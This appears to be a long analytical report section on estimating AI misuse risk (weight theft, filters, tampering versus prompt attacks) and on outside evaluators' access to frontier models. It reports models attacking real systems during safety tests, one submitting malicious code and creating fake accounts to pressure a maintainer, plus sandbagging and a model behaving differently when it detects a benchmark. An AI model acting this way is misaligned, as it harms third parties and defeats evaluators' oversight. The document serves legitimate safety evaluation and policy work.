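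A blog post on Anthropic's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's security standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic concedes that no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers. It lists ten controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave its systems, but it redacted caveats on six of them. A critic, in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, doubts that the protections extend to employees of the cloud companies that host the models.

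The August report gives a reason to expect $p$ to rise. As Anthropic makes it harder to misuse or copy its models through the service, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. A better filter could therefore lower $R_{\text{prompt}}$ while raising $p$.

The track record is reassuring but short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Suppose this covers five developers over three years, or 15 developer-years. If each developer had an 18% chance of having its weights stolen each year, there would still be a 5% chance of no thefts in that time. The record also excludes any theft that nobody noticed or disclosed.

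In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* described how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, got into OpenAI. The break-in is evidence of weak points in OpenAI's security, but getting into some of a company's systems falls far short of copying its weights.

Only one of these sources forecasts theft directly, and its estimate comes from just six forecasters. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* asked whether anyone would steal or leak the weights of any frontier lab's AI system before 2030, and the median answer was 65%. If ten labs faced equal and independent risks, that would mean about a 10% chance for each lab over five years, or 2% a year. The chance for one particular model would be lower, since a lab has several.

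These figures support an illustrative value of a few per cent, but not a precise estimate. For attackers with state backing, the assessments show little more than that a determined attempt might succeed. An evaluator worried about such attackers should report the 91% separately, because a small $p$ would give it little weight in an average.

### Routes that the formula leaves out

The formula treats everyone who hasn't stolen the weights as an ordinary user of the public service, but some people have better access. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had exempted some customers from its biology filters, including up to 10,000 people at one large life sciences company. Anthropic vets these customers, and the exemptions have legitimate uses, but each one could let an attacker avoid the filters by taking over an account or getting a job at an exempted company.

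People can also get unfiltered access by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 contractors who rated the models' answers used the models without the filters that block dangerous biology. The setting that switched off the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what the filters would have flagged. A later review of the saved conversations found no evidence of concerning misuse. But the February report had rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons "very low" while the gap was open, and Anthropic has since corrected that rating.

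A fuller formula would have a third term. If $u$ is the chance that an attacker gets unfiltered access without the weights, then

$$E=(1-p-u)\,R_{\text{filtered}}+u\,R_{\text{unfiltered}}+p\,R_{\text{weights}}.$$

The new term makes no difference to the Llama example, because the suppression is in the weights and the 7% was measured without filters. It matters much more for a model that has the dangerous knowledge and relies on filters to keep that knowledge from users.

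Attackers can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by collecting its answers and training another model on them. This is called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to US agencies, six AI companies based in China did this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Whoever trains the copy has its weights, so the original developer's filters don't apply to it.

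Distillation works less well for abilities that the model never shows. If a service refuses every question about hazardous biology, there are no answers on that subject to copy, although training on its other answers may still make the copy better at biology in general. Anthropic tested its defences, which shorten and rephrase the model's visible reasoning, by training other models on the resulting transcripts. According to the blog post on the August report, the defences clearly reduced those models' gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed.

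### When the model lacks the ability

Weight access raises a risk estimate only if the weights contain a capability that prompts can't elicit, or if an attacker can add one by further training. In Che and colleagues' experiments, tampering raised the original, unsuppressed Llama model's score from 0.70 to 0.71, while prompts raised it slightly more, to 0.75. The model had no suppressed knowledge to recover, so having the weights gave an attacker almost no advantage.

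The same can be true of a model that isn't good enough at a dangerous task to help much, even when it cooperates fully. Anthropic ran a trial in which people had two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans from a group with only the internet scored 25% on average. Plans from a group that also had Claude Sonnet 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 42%, or 1.70 times as much. Anthropic had set 2.8 times, or a score of about 70%, as the threshold for requiring stronger protections.

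If Sonnet 4 were released in the same two ways, and its filters worked so well that users of the service got no help at all, the closed release would give a score of 25% without theft and 42% with it. At $p=0.05$, the expected score would be about 26%. An open release would also give 42%, which is far below the threshold. Neither the type of release nor the value of $p$ changes the decision, because Sonnet 4's limited ability limits the risk in every case. Anthropic makes this argument about its less capable models, saying that they would add little catastrophic risk "even if fully accessible".

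The argument is much weaker for Claude Opus 4. With its help, plans scored 63%, or 2.53 times the internet-only score, which is also below the threshold. But Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points either way, so the true ratio could be from 2.0 to 3.0. Although every participant still made critical mistakes, the company would no longer rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

Anthropic has since required those safeguards for all models at least as capable as Opus 4 and reserves the expensive trials for models below the frontier. Evaluators of the strongest models of late 2026 therefore probably cannot rely on an ability ceiling for biology. The argument remains useful for small or specialised models, and for tasks that are still too hard for the best models.

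Evaluators should check that the ceiling is actually an upper limit before relying on it. Testing a version of a model without refusals measures its existing abilities, but someone with the weights can also train it to improve them. In OpenAI's gpt-oss study, extra biology training added at most about 5 points to any test score. If a thief could add 5 points to Sonnet 4's score, it would be 47%, or 1.9 times the internet-only score, and the conclusion would not change.

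If training had suppressed the model's knowledge, as in the rerouted Llama model, the ceiling could be badly wrong, so a low score supports the ceiling only if fine-tuning doesn't raise the score much. The trial also tested planning, and Anthropic says it is hard to tell from such tests how much a model would help with a real project lasting months.

### Using a tampering result for a closed system

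The 91% can also serve as a cautious ceiling on what people could get from the closed service using prompts nobody has found yet. Such a ceiling is most useful when the tampering result is low, because the developer may then not need to show that its filters are hard to evade. It also makes sense before the filters exist or before anyone has seriously tried to evade them.

Che and colleagues found some support for treating tampering and prompt attacks as related. Across their 65 models, three factors accounted for 89% of the variation in how well 11 attacks worked, which suggests that many of them exploit similar weaknesses. But fine-tuning on biology papers behaved differently from the other attacks, which may be why it predicted the success of prompt attacks less well than milder alterations did.

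A secret prompt attack beat fine-tuning on a few of these models, so an evaluator should take the highest result across tampering and prompt attacks and add a margin.

When the tampering result is high, using it as the estimate for a closed system can greatly overstate the risk. Someone who has fine-tuned a stolen model can ask it as many questions as they like, while a customer has to find a jailbreak, get it past the filters and keep using it without losing the account. A jailbreak that works only briefly is of limited use for a long project such as making a biological weapon. Anthropic also says that many jailbreaks make the model's answers worse, often much worse, although it has done only limited testing.

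Jailbreaks may also stop working once the developer learns of them. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and an average of more than 100 hackers take part each month. It also hires firms to search criminal forums for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. These measures are a good reason to put the estimate for the public service below 91%, but they don't show how far below. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, thezvi observes that the UK AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. If so, a lack of successful bounty claims is weak evidence about what an attacker as skilled as the institute could do.

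An evaluator also shouldn't give credit for a safeguard just because it exists. Monitoring, for example, reduces risk only to the extent that somebody acts on the results in time. In February, Anthropic said it was putting less emphasis on reviewing biology conversations after the fact, because it had rarely been able to act on the results. By August it was moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch misuse spread over many harmless-looking requests.

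For the rerouted model, a fair report on the closed release would give 7% as what known prompts recovered, 91% as the upper bound, and any tests of the filters as evidence of where the true value falls between them. The range is wide, but reporting only one number would obscure that most of the uncertainty is about prompts nobody has tried.

### Checking someone else's estimate

*SoK*, a survey by Hong, Wu and colleagues, treats each measurement of attack success as specific to one combination of model, attack, defence, set of requests and judge. To turn a published result into a risk estimate, a reader also needs to know what access and resources the attacker had. The table lists seven things to check, each with a comparison that would be misleading without that check.

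| What to check | A misleading comparison |
|---|---|
| Access | The rerouted Llama model scored 0.28 after prompt attacks, and the version protected by TAR scored 0.36 after tampering. The rerouted model looks safer, but tampering raises it to 0.66. |
| Compute | One team reports 5% success with one attempt per request, and another reports 40% with ten. If attempts are independent, the two results are the same. |
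| Optimiser | The best older algorithm got past OpenAI's safeguard model 47.5% of the time, and one written by an AI agent did so 80% of the time. The model did not change between the tests. |
| Safeguards on or off | A closed model tested through its filtered service does better than an open model tested alone. The whole difference may come from the filters. |
| Refusal or ability | Claude Sonnet 4 without safeguards answers more harmful requests than Claude Opus 4 with them. Without safeguards on either, Opus 4 gives more help. |
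| Best attack or average | One attack succeeds 90% of the time and four others never succeed. The average is 18%, but an attacker would use the one that works. |
| Scoring method | A score of 0.28 is 40% of the original 0.70, so prompts seem to have recovered 40% of the knowledge. After allowing for guessing, the share is 7%. |

If a report doesn't state the attacker's access or whether the filters were on, readers can't tell which system the number describes. A small budget or an old optimiser is a less serious fault, because the result is still a lower bound if the scoring is sound.

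A low success rate doesn't necessarily show that a model is safe. As *SoK* points out, a model may fail to carry out a disguised request because it didn't understand it. Adding a defence can also turn a safe answer into a harmful one, so an evaluator can't assume that the success rate is lower with safeguards on. Judges can disagree widely about the same answers, so comparing two reports is of little use unless both used the same scoring method.

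The 7% and 91% figures also have some of these weaknesses. Both come from the best attack in their group and are adjusted for guessing, but they measure multiple-choice answers rather than useful help with a weapon. The fine-tuning was also very short, so the true figure for tampering may be above 91%, though not by much.

The figure for prompts is much less certain. Che and colleagues used five prompt attacks, and stronger optimisers have appeared since. If a better search could recover 30% of the knowledge, the expected share for the closed release at $p=0.05$ would be 33% instead of 11%. Theft alone would raise it that much only if $p$ were above 30%. When theft is unlikely, a developer can therefore learn more about its closed model's risk by improving the prompt search than by refining its estimate of $p$.

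## Deciding how much access outside evaluators should get

A developer can run any test on its model that someone who stole or downloaded the weights could run, but outside evaluators can run only the tests the developer allows. This restriction matters because anyone who doubts the developer's figures depends on those evaluators. Giving evaluators a copy of the weights would remove the restriction, but they rarely need one, because the developer can run nearly all the useful tests on its own computers at their request. The harder decisions are which tests to allow, how to protect both sides' secrets, and how to stop a model without safeguards from doing damage during the tests.

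### The argument that queries are not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper access. At the time, the publicly known outside audits of leading models had relied on queries and a little documentation. Casper and colleagues argued that queries miss important failures, that access to a model's internals and to company documents helps find them, and that developers can provide both safely.

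Evaluators who can only query a model have far too many possible inputs to test. They have to guess which ones matter, so they tend to miss failures that don't resemble their guesses, such as hidden triggers. They also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. These problems still hold, although a developer can solve the one with filters by switching them off for the evaluator.

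Later evidence gives less support to the claim that gradients make attacks stronger. Casper and colleagues described many query-only attacks as indirect or inefficient versions of gradient-based ones. They cited adversarial strings developed on open models that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, though the effect on Claude 2 was tiny. Later tests found that such strings rarely transfer between unrelated models and that searches using only text replies often beat standard gradient searches. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that gradients are harder to use on text than on images and that some query-only attacks were competitive. They wanted evaluators to be able to use both kinds of search because each finds different failures. That is still a good reason, since gradient searches produce strings that no human tester would think to type.

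Evidence from fine-tuning strongly supports giving outside evaluators more than query access. "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argued in 2024 that fine-tuning could reveal dormant abilities. Che and colleagues later recovered far more suppressed knowledge by altering models than with their best prompts. Queries to the unaltered models would not have shown how much of that knowledge remained.

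Casper and colleagues also hoped that studying a model's internals could show that a failure is absent, which queries can never do. Their example is a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be good evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics. But a capable model will almost certainly represent what the user has just told it, whether or not it flatters them, so very few models would pass this test. A classifier can also fail because it is a poor classifier, as happened with one of the two sandbagging models in the auditing game.

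Evaluators need access to documents, including training methods, source code and internal test results. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access. It saves time because the developer already has fine-tuning settings that work, and finding them for a large model can take weeks or months. It can also help evaluators correct errors that testing would not reveal. For example, METR improved OpenAI's estimate for gpt-oss by reading a draft and some transcripts, without running the model.

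Developers might accept all this and still refuse full access because a leak would be too damaging. Casper and colleagues propose what they call de facto white-box access, in which evaluators can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison of techniques, this allows every test that full access allows, including gradient-based attacks, work on activations and fine-tuning.

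Casper and colleagues conclude that audit reports should state what access the auditors had, and that closer scrutiny needs more access. This doesn't mean every model needs the deepest audit. But they worried that shallow audits would become the norm, because companies have reasons to prefer shallow audits and early practices tend to end up in regulation. They quote Google, which told the European Union in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than direct access to its source code. A weak audit can also do harm if it makes the public trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

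### The case for queries as a minimum

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, ask what access an auditor needs. They consider access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture and the finished model. The same data, procedure or architecture can produce models that behave quite differently, so auditors have to test the finished model to learn how it will behave in use. Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should at minimum be able to query it.

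They see four advantages in queries:

- The developer reveals little about its technology or data.
- Auditors can test the system before release, on situations that haven't come up yet.
- The same test works on different models, even after a change of architecture.
- Repeating a test is cheap, and the model can't misreport its preferences as a human recruiter could.

Two of these are weaker for worst-case estimates of frontier models. A standard test makes models easy to compare, but attackers adapt their methods to the model. Meta-SecAlign withstood a fixed set of attacks but not those Nasr and colleagues tailored to it. Cen and Alur also call the results of query tests "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. That is reasonable for software that scores job applications, but newer language models may detect the test and behave differently. In peralice's experiment,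 Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less when told its task was part of a benchmark.

Cen and Alur don't claim that queries are always sufficient. They treat an audit as a hypothesis test, which helps to show when an auditor needs more. Let $f$ be the system and $g$ a requirement, with $f$ complying when $g(f)\le 0$. They write a limit on the worst case as

$$g(f)=\max_{x\in S}\ell(f(x),x)-\eta,$$

where $S$ is a set of inputs, $\ell$ measures the harm in the output and $\eta$ is the most harm allowed.

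An auditor who starts by presuming that the system complies can reject that presumption after one answer with harm above $\eta$, and queries can produce such an answer. If they don't, the auditor still hasn't confirmed compliance, and more queries of the same kind won't confirm it. An auditor can instead presume that the system does not comply and leave the developer to prove that it does. For a language model, no realistic number of queries can prove compliance without assumptions about the untested inputs.

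Who bears the burden of proof also affects what developers disclose. If an auditor must pass any system it can't prove unsafe, the developer gains by withholding evidence, whereas a developer that has to prove safety gains by providing it. A regulator could, for example, presume that people can recover a model's suppressed knowledge until fine-tuning tests suggest otherwise. The developer would then have a good reason to arrange those tests, although even many failed attempts to recover the knowledge would not prove that it can't be recovered.

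The main example in Cen and Alur's paper is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of hiring software. These audits compare how often the software selects applicants from different groups. With 1,000 queries per group, each selection rate has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, so an auditor has little use for gradients or weights. Cen and Alur doubt that this law requires more than queries. Much of their apparent disagreement with Casper and colleagues therefore comes from the different purposes of the audits they consider, since queries measure averages well but are poor at ruling out rare or hidden failures.

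### What a developer can grant

"More access" can mean several different things. The table lists seven options, the error each can reduce in a worst-case estimate, and the main risk each creates.

| What the evaluator gets | Error it reduces | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Queries with filters off | Mistaking the filters' effect for the model's own limits | The model may give harmful answers or act on real systems |
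| Helpful-only model | Mistaking refusals for lack of ability | An evaluator or intruder could misuse it |
| Token probabilities | Random error from small samples, and some weak prompt searches | They can reveal details of the architecture |
| Fine-tuning run by the developer | Missing suppressed or deliberately hidden abilities | It creates more dangerous versions, and the developer sees the evaluator's data |
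| Reading and steering activations | Missing the effects of test recognition | Outsiders may be able to reconstruct parts of the model |
| Weights in a secure facility | Missing alterations that a fine-tuning service can't make | Theft, and the cost of preventing it |
| Review of the developer's own tests | Faulty methods, unclear thresholds and selective reporting | Leaks of company secrets or hazardous findings |

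Switching off filters and providing a helpful-only model takes the developer little effort and can change the result a lot. Removing refusals, for example, accounted for most of gpt-oss's final score on long biology answers. But neither helps much if training has suppressed the ability itself, or if the model is sandbagging for a reason other than refusal.

Token probabilities mainly make measurements more precise. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly and answers each one once, chance alone gives its total score a standard error of 5 points. An evaluator who can read the probability of each answer removes that error without repeating any questions. Probabilities can also help with rare events. If the service scores text that the evaluator supplies, the evaluator can calculate the probability of a particular harmful reply, even if it is one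 in a million, without sampling until the reply appears. This works only for replies the evaluator thinks to check.

When the developer runs the fine-tuning, the evaluator supplies the examples and settings and then queries the altered model. This arrangement allows most of the tampering that was informative in earlier experiments, including the training on a single worked example that restored the hidden abilities of both sandbagging models. The developer has to switch off its usual screening of training data, or the filters will reject the examples the test needs.

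Evaluators who have access only to a fine-tuning service can still miss some attacks. Kuo and colleagues got past SEAM, a defence against harmful fine-tuning, by erasing the refusal direction from the weights. An evaluator limited to fine-tuning could have tested SEAM thoroughly and missed this. For an open-weight release, evaluators therefore need to be able to edit weights, prune them and store them at lower precision, since anyone who downloads the model can do the same. For a closed model, these alterations matter only when estimating the risk from someone who steals the weights.

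Steering is most useful for studying how a model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested, and Apollo Research has asked for access to it for that reason. Steering is less useful for measuring what a cooperative model knows.

Reviewing a developer's own tests can reveal weaknesses in its evidence that access to the model's weights would not. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), that rating relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, because the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests.

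An access option is worthwhile only if it could change a decision. If a helpful-only model scores 30 points below a danger threshold and further training usually adds about 5, fine-tuning is unlikely to change the conclusion. Fine-tuning is the most important test if the model scores 3 points below the threshold, or if the developer says that training has removed the dangerous knowledge.

### A proposal for three levels

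Charnock and colleagues combine these options into three access levels. They also consider how much information and time evaluators get, and try to match each level to a phrase in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code calls for "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative" processes.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit | Phrase in the EU code |
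|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query access | Minimal | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | Intermediate access | Substantial | Significant jumps in ability | State of the art |
| AL3 | Weight access | Comprehensive | Step-changes in ability, or releases that depend on the evaluation | More innovative processes |

Minimal information might be a list of safeguards and a yes-or-no statement about internal results. OpenAI once gave METR such a statement, confirming that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Substantial information includes test methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals. Comprehensive information includes full internal reports and transcripts.

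The labels are useful, but the lowest one, query access, covers a wide range. Charnock and colleagues include helpful-only models, early training versions, raw reasoning and disabled filters under it. Before a release, one evaluator with query access might test the model with its refusals and filters in place, while another might test a version with neither. A report that gives only the access level therefore omits whether these safeguards were active, which is one of the most important facts about the test.

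The general definition lists fine-tuning under weight access, but the detailed list puts fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data in the middle level. The top level adds control over the loss function, which determines what the training rewards. The middle level would probably be enough for most tests of suppressed knowledge.

Setting the level of access by how much a model has improved has two problems. Evaluators may need deeper access to discover that a model's abilities have jumped. The rule also gives little weight to how the developer will release the model. A modest upgrade to an open-weight model may need more tampering tests than a large upgrade to a closed one, because the public will be able to alter the open-weight model. Charnock and colleagues note that fine-tuning access is especially valuable for models that users can modify, and a better rule would make users' ability to modify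 the model one of the main criteria.

Time limits can cancel out the benefit of good access. According to Charnock and colleagues, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations under the EU code, while outside teams had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, evaluators can usually find obvious weaknesses with existing tools but can't build new tests or rerun failed ones. A week of full access may therefore add little beyond what a month of good query access provides. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so evaluators may test a different version from the one the public gets.

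### Letting evaluators run tests without taking the weights

The simplest secure arrangement is a service that accepts an evaluator's test, runs it on the developer's computers and returns the result. One design gives evaluators full access to a mock model and mock data, so they can write and debug their tests before the developer runs them on the real model and data.

Outsiders can sometimes work out weights that never leave the developer's servers. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$. Someone who sees both $x$ and $Wx$ for enough inputs can solve for $W$, and if $x$ contains 4,096 numbers, 4,096 independent inputs are enough. Casper and colleagues give a similar warning and add that sharing a small part of the weights may be safer than sharing products like these. They suggest letting the developer object to particular requests and having someone else settle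 the dispute. A developer could also return less, such as a probe's score instead of the full activations.

Evaluators can instead work inside the developer's building on machines that don't let them copy anything. This gives them more freedom than a remote service would, but they have to travel and the developer has to supervise them. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditors also routinely handle secrets, under confidentiality agreements, professional standards and legal limits on conflicts of interest.

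Evaluators also have information to keep from developers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) uses a held-out test set as its main example. A developer that sees the questions could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and every later score on that test would be too high or misleadingly safe. The problem is worst when the developer runs the fine-tuning, because it normally needs to load the evaluator's examples onto its own computers.

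Secure enclaves could protect both the developer and the evaluator. An enclave is a sealed part of a processor that can run a program without letting the machine's owner read the data inside. The developer would load the weights, the evaluator would load the test, and each would see only the agreed result. A developer can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran a stated computation without revealing the weights. Charnock and colleagues think such tools probably need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large models. Existing enclaves also require every party to be online at the same time.

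These methods protect tests that are already written. They're less suited to exploratory work, where an evaluator uses each result to decide what to try next. A worst-case search depends on adapting to what the model does, so working on site may be worth the extra trouble.

### Theft, secrets and staff time

Every extra person or system with access to the weights makes theft slightly more likely. As a rough example, for the Llama model whose biology knowledge was suppressed with representation rerouting, each additional percentage point in the chance of theft raised the expected share of knowledge recovered by about 0.84 points. An evaluation that added a tenth of a point to the chance of theft would therefore raise the expected share by less than a tenth of a point. In return, evaluators would learn from fine-tuning that a thief could recover 91% of the knowledge, not the 7% estimated from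 prompting.

The comparison is only illustrative. Someone who stole a frontier model would also get all its other abilities, and the better estimate is valuable only if the developer acts on it. But if evaluators work on the developer's machines, the added risk should be smaller than it would be with a second copy elsewhere. For an open-weight release, the concern mostly disappears, because the developer is about to publish the weights. A leak would only bring the release forward, unless the evaluation would have led the developer not to publish.

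Trade secrets are harder to protect because evaluators remember what they learn. Charnock and colleagues worry that people who review several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that a company's own employees may be a greater risk, since competitors regularly recruit them. A developer can limit leaks through evaluators by showing them only what their test requires. Someone measuring how well a model plans a cyberattack probably doesn't need to know how the developer selected its training data.

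Outside access may also improve security. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could then fix weaknesses that a thief or a misbehaving model might have used.

Staffing may limit outside access more than security does. The developer needs staff to set up access and answer questions, often just before a release. Few evaluators can run large training experiments, which is why OpenAI asked outsiders to review its work on gpt-oss instead of repeating it. In September 2026, Anthropic and Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). This investment would help, although money from a developer raises questions about independence.

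### When the test itself causes harm

Several models attacked real organisations during safety tests in 2026. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) lists disclosures that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked outside systems during testing. Anthropic described four cases of its own in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on.

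In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and no cyber safeguards. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model the target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Evaluators therefore can't rely on instructions to control such a model.

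A model with its filters off, a set of tools and a network connection was enough to cause these incidents, without anyone outside the developer holding the weights. Charnock and colleagues would class those conditions as query access, the lowest of their three levels, but in these cases it did more immediate damage than reading activations could have. A tier system that measures only how much of the model an evaluator can see will therefore give some of the most dangerous tests its lowest risk ranking.

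Evaluators still have to remove the safeguards to learn what someone who stole the weights could do, but they can disconnect the model from real systems. This makes some tests less realistic because the model can't search current websites or interact with unknown software, though a local copy of a network is enough for most hacking exercises. Evaluators also need to check the isolation themselves, since everyone in Anthropic's four cases believed it was already in place.

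Anthropic has since resumed outside cybersecurity testing and set security requirements for evaluators, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. The requirements address a gap in responsibility, because the developer may own the model while someone else owns the test network. But they could also exclude small academic groups that can't afford the controls. A developer could avoid excluding them by providing an isolated network along with the model.

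### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the most extensive arrangement made public so far. Since October 2026, six people from METR have had access similar to employees', with company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

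Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These are better terms than METR had for its review of gpt-oss, when it needed OpenAI's approval to publish the report and OpenAI made it remove a passage.

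The term "employee-like" leaves unclear whether METR can fine-tune models, compute gradients or copy weights. Anthropic's own assessors use helpful-only models and steer activations, so METR could presumably do the same with similar tools. METR is much less likely to be able to copy the weights, because even employees need a second person's approval to access them. METR's first report could settle the question by listing the operations it was able to run.

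METR's earlier reviews relied on different evidence. For its review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. This material helps evaluators check a company's reasoning, but it doesn't let them test for themselves what training could bring out of the model. The new arrangement would be a much larger step if it lets them do that.

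OpenAI announced its own agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The announcement's general terms don't show how much access any one assessment will involve, because an agreed scope could include fine-tuning and activations or exclude both.

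Critics doubt that access will make these evaluators effective. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), written before the October terms came out, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has only authority that the company can withdraw. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally, but these don't address social ties.

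For worst-case estimates, the most serious of these objections is probably that companies can withdraw access. An evaluator that expects to lose access after an unwelcome finding has a reason to soften the finding, and deeper access gives it more to lose. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a separate body accredit and fund evaluators, since companies currently choose who assesses them. This funding would remove one source of pressure, but the company would still control access unless a law or contract guaranteed it.

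Evaluators with good access can still produce weak results, a concern behind Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The experiments on language models support this. With full access to the weights, one poorly configured gradient search did worse than sending the harmful requests unchanged, and in the auditing game a team with the weights got one of five verdicts right.

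Embedded evaluators' results are particularly hard to repeat, because nobody without similar access can rerun a test on unreleased weights inside a company. The evaluators could publish their method, budget and scoring rules, and run the same test on an open-weight model, where anyone can check the result. A second evaluator with such access could then repeat the confidential part.

### What laws and codes require

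The European Union has the clearest legal power. Article 92 of its AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model, either to check compliance when the developer's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through programming interfaces or other suitable technical means, including source code. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

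Article 92 doesn't mention weights, gradients or fine-tuning. "Other suitable technical means" seems broad enough to cover a fine-tuning service or a session in a secure facility, but a developer could dispute whether a particular request was necessary. Only the Commission and the experts it appoints have this power, so it gives no access to an independent evaluator who wants to check a company's claims.

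The EU code of practice covers the more common case, in which a developer that has signed it arranges an outside evaluation. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code requires appropriate access without saying what that means for any given model. The code also ties the standard to best practice, so if companies mostly offer queries, queries remain the best practice. Casper and colleagues feared that shallow audits would become permanent in this way. But if employee-like access becomes common, a company that offers only a week of queries will find it harder to call that the state of the art.

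The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, sets minimum operating conditions in its AEF-1 standard. The standard requires enough technical access to assess the characteristics being evaluated, so it doesn't require weights for tests that don't need them. Under this rule, an evaluator who can't alter a model shouldn't make worst-case claims about how it withstands alteration. But the standard doesn't list which claims require fine-tuning, gradients or weights, so each evaluator has to negotiate that access with the developer.

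US arrangements for giving outside evaluators access are mostly voluntary. The NTIA, a federal agency, recognised in *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) that independent evaluators sometimes need access that only developers can give. Anthropic has since signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, but the pledge does not specify how much access they will get.

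The US government also has a voluntary framework for testing models, but it has declined to release key documents about it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement in September with a nonprofit that had sued for the records. Without those documents, outsiders can't tell whether the testers behind a favourable government result altered the model or only prompted it.

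The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release by arrangement with developers. Its test of Claude Mythos 5 shows that these arrangements can include access to a model without cyber safeguards, which the public doesn't get. That test didn't require the weights, and it doesn't show whether the institute could have fine-tuned the model.
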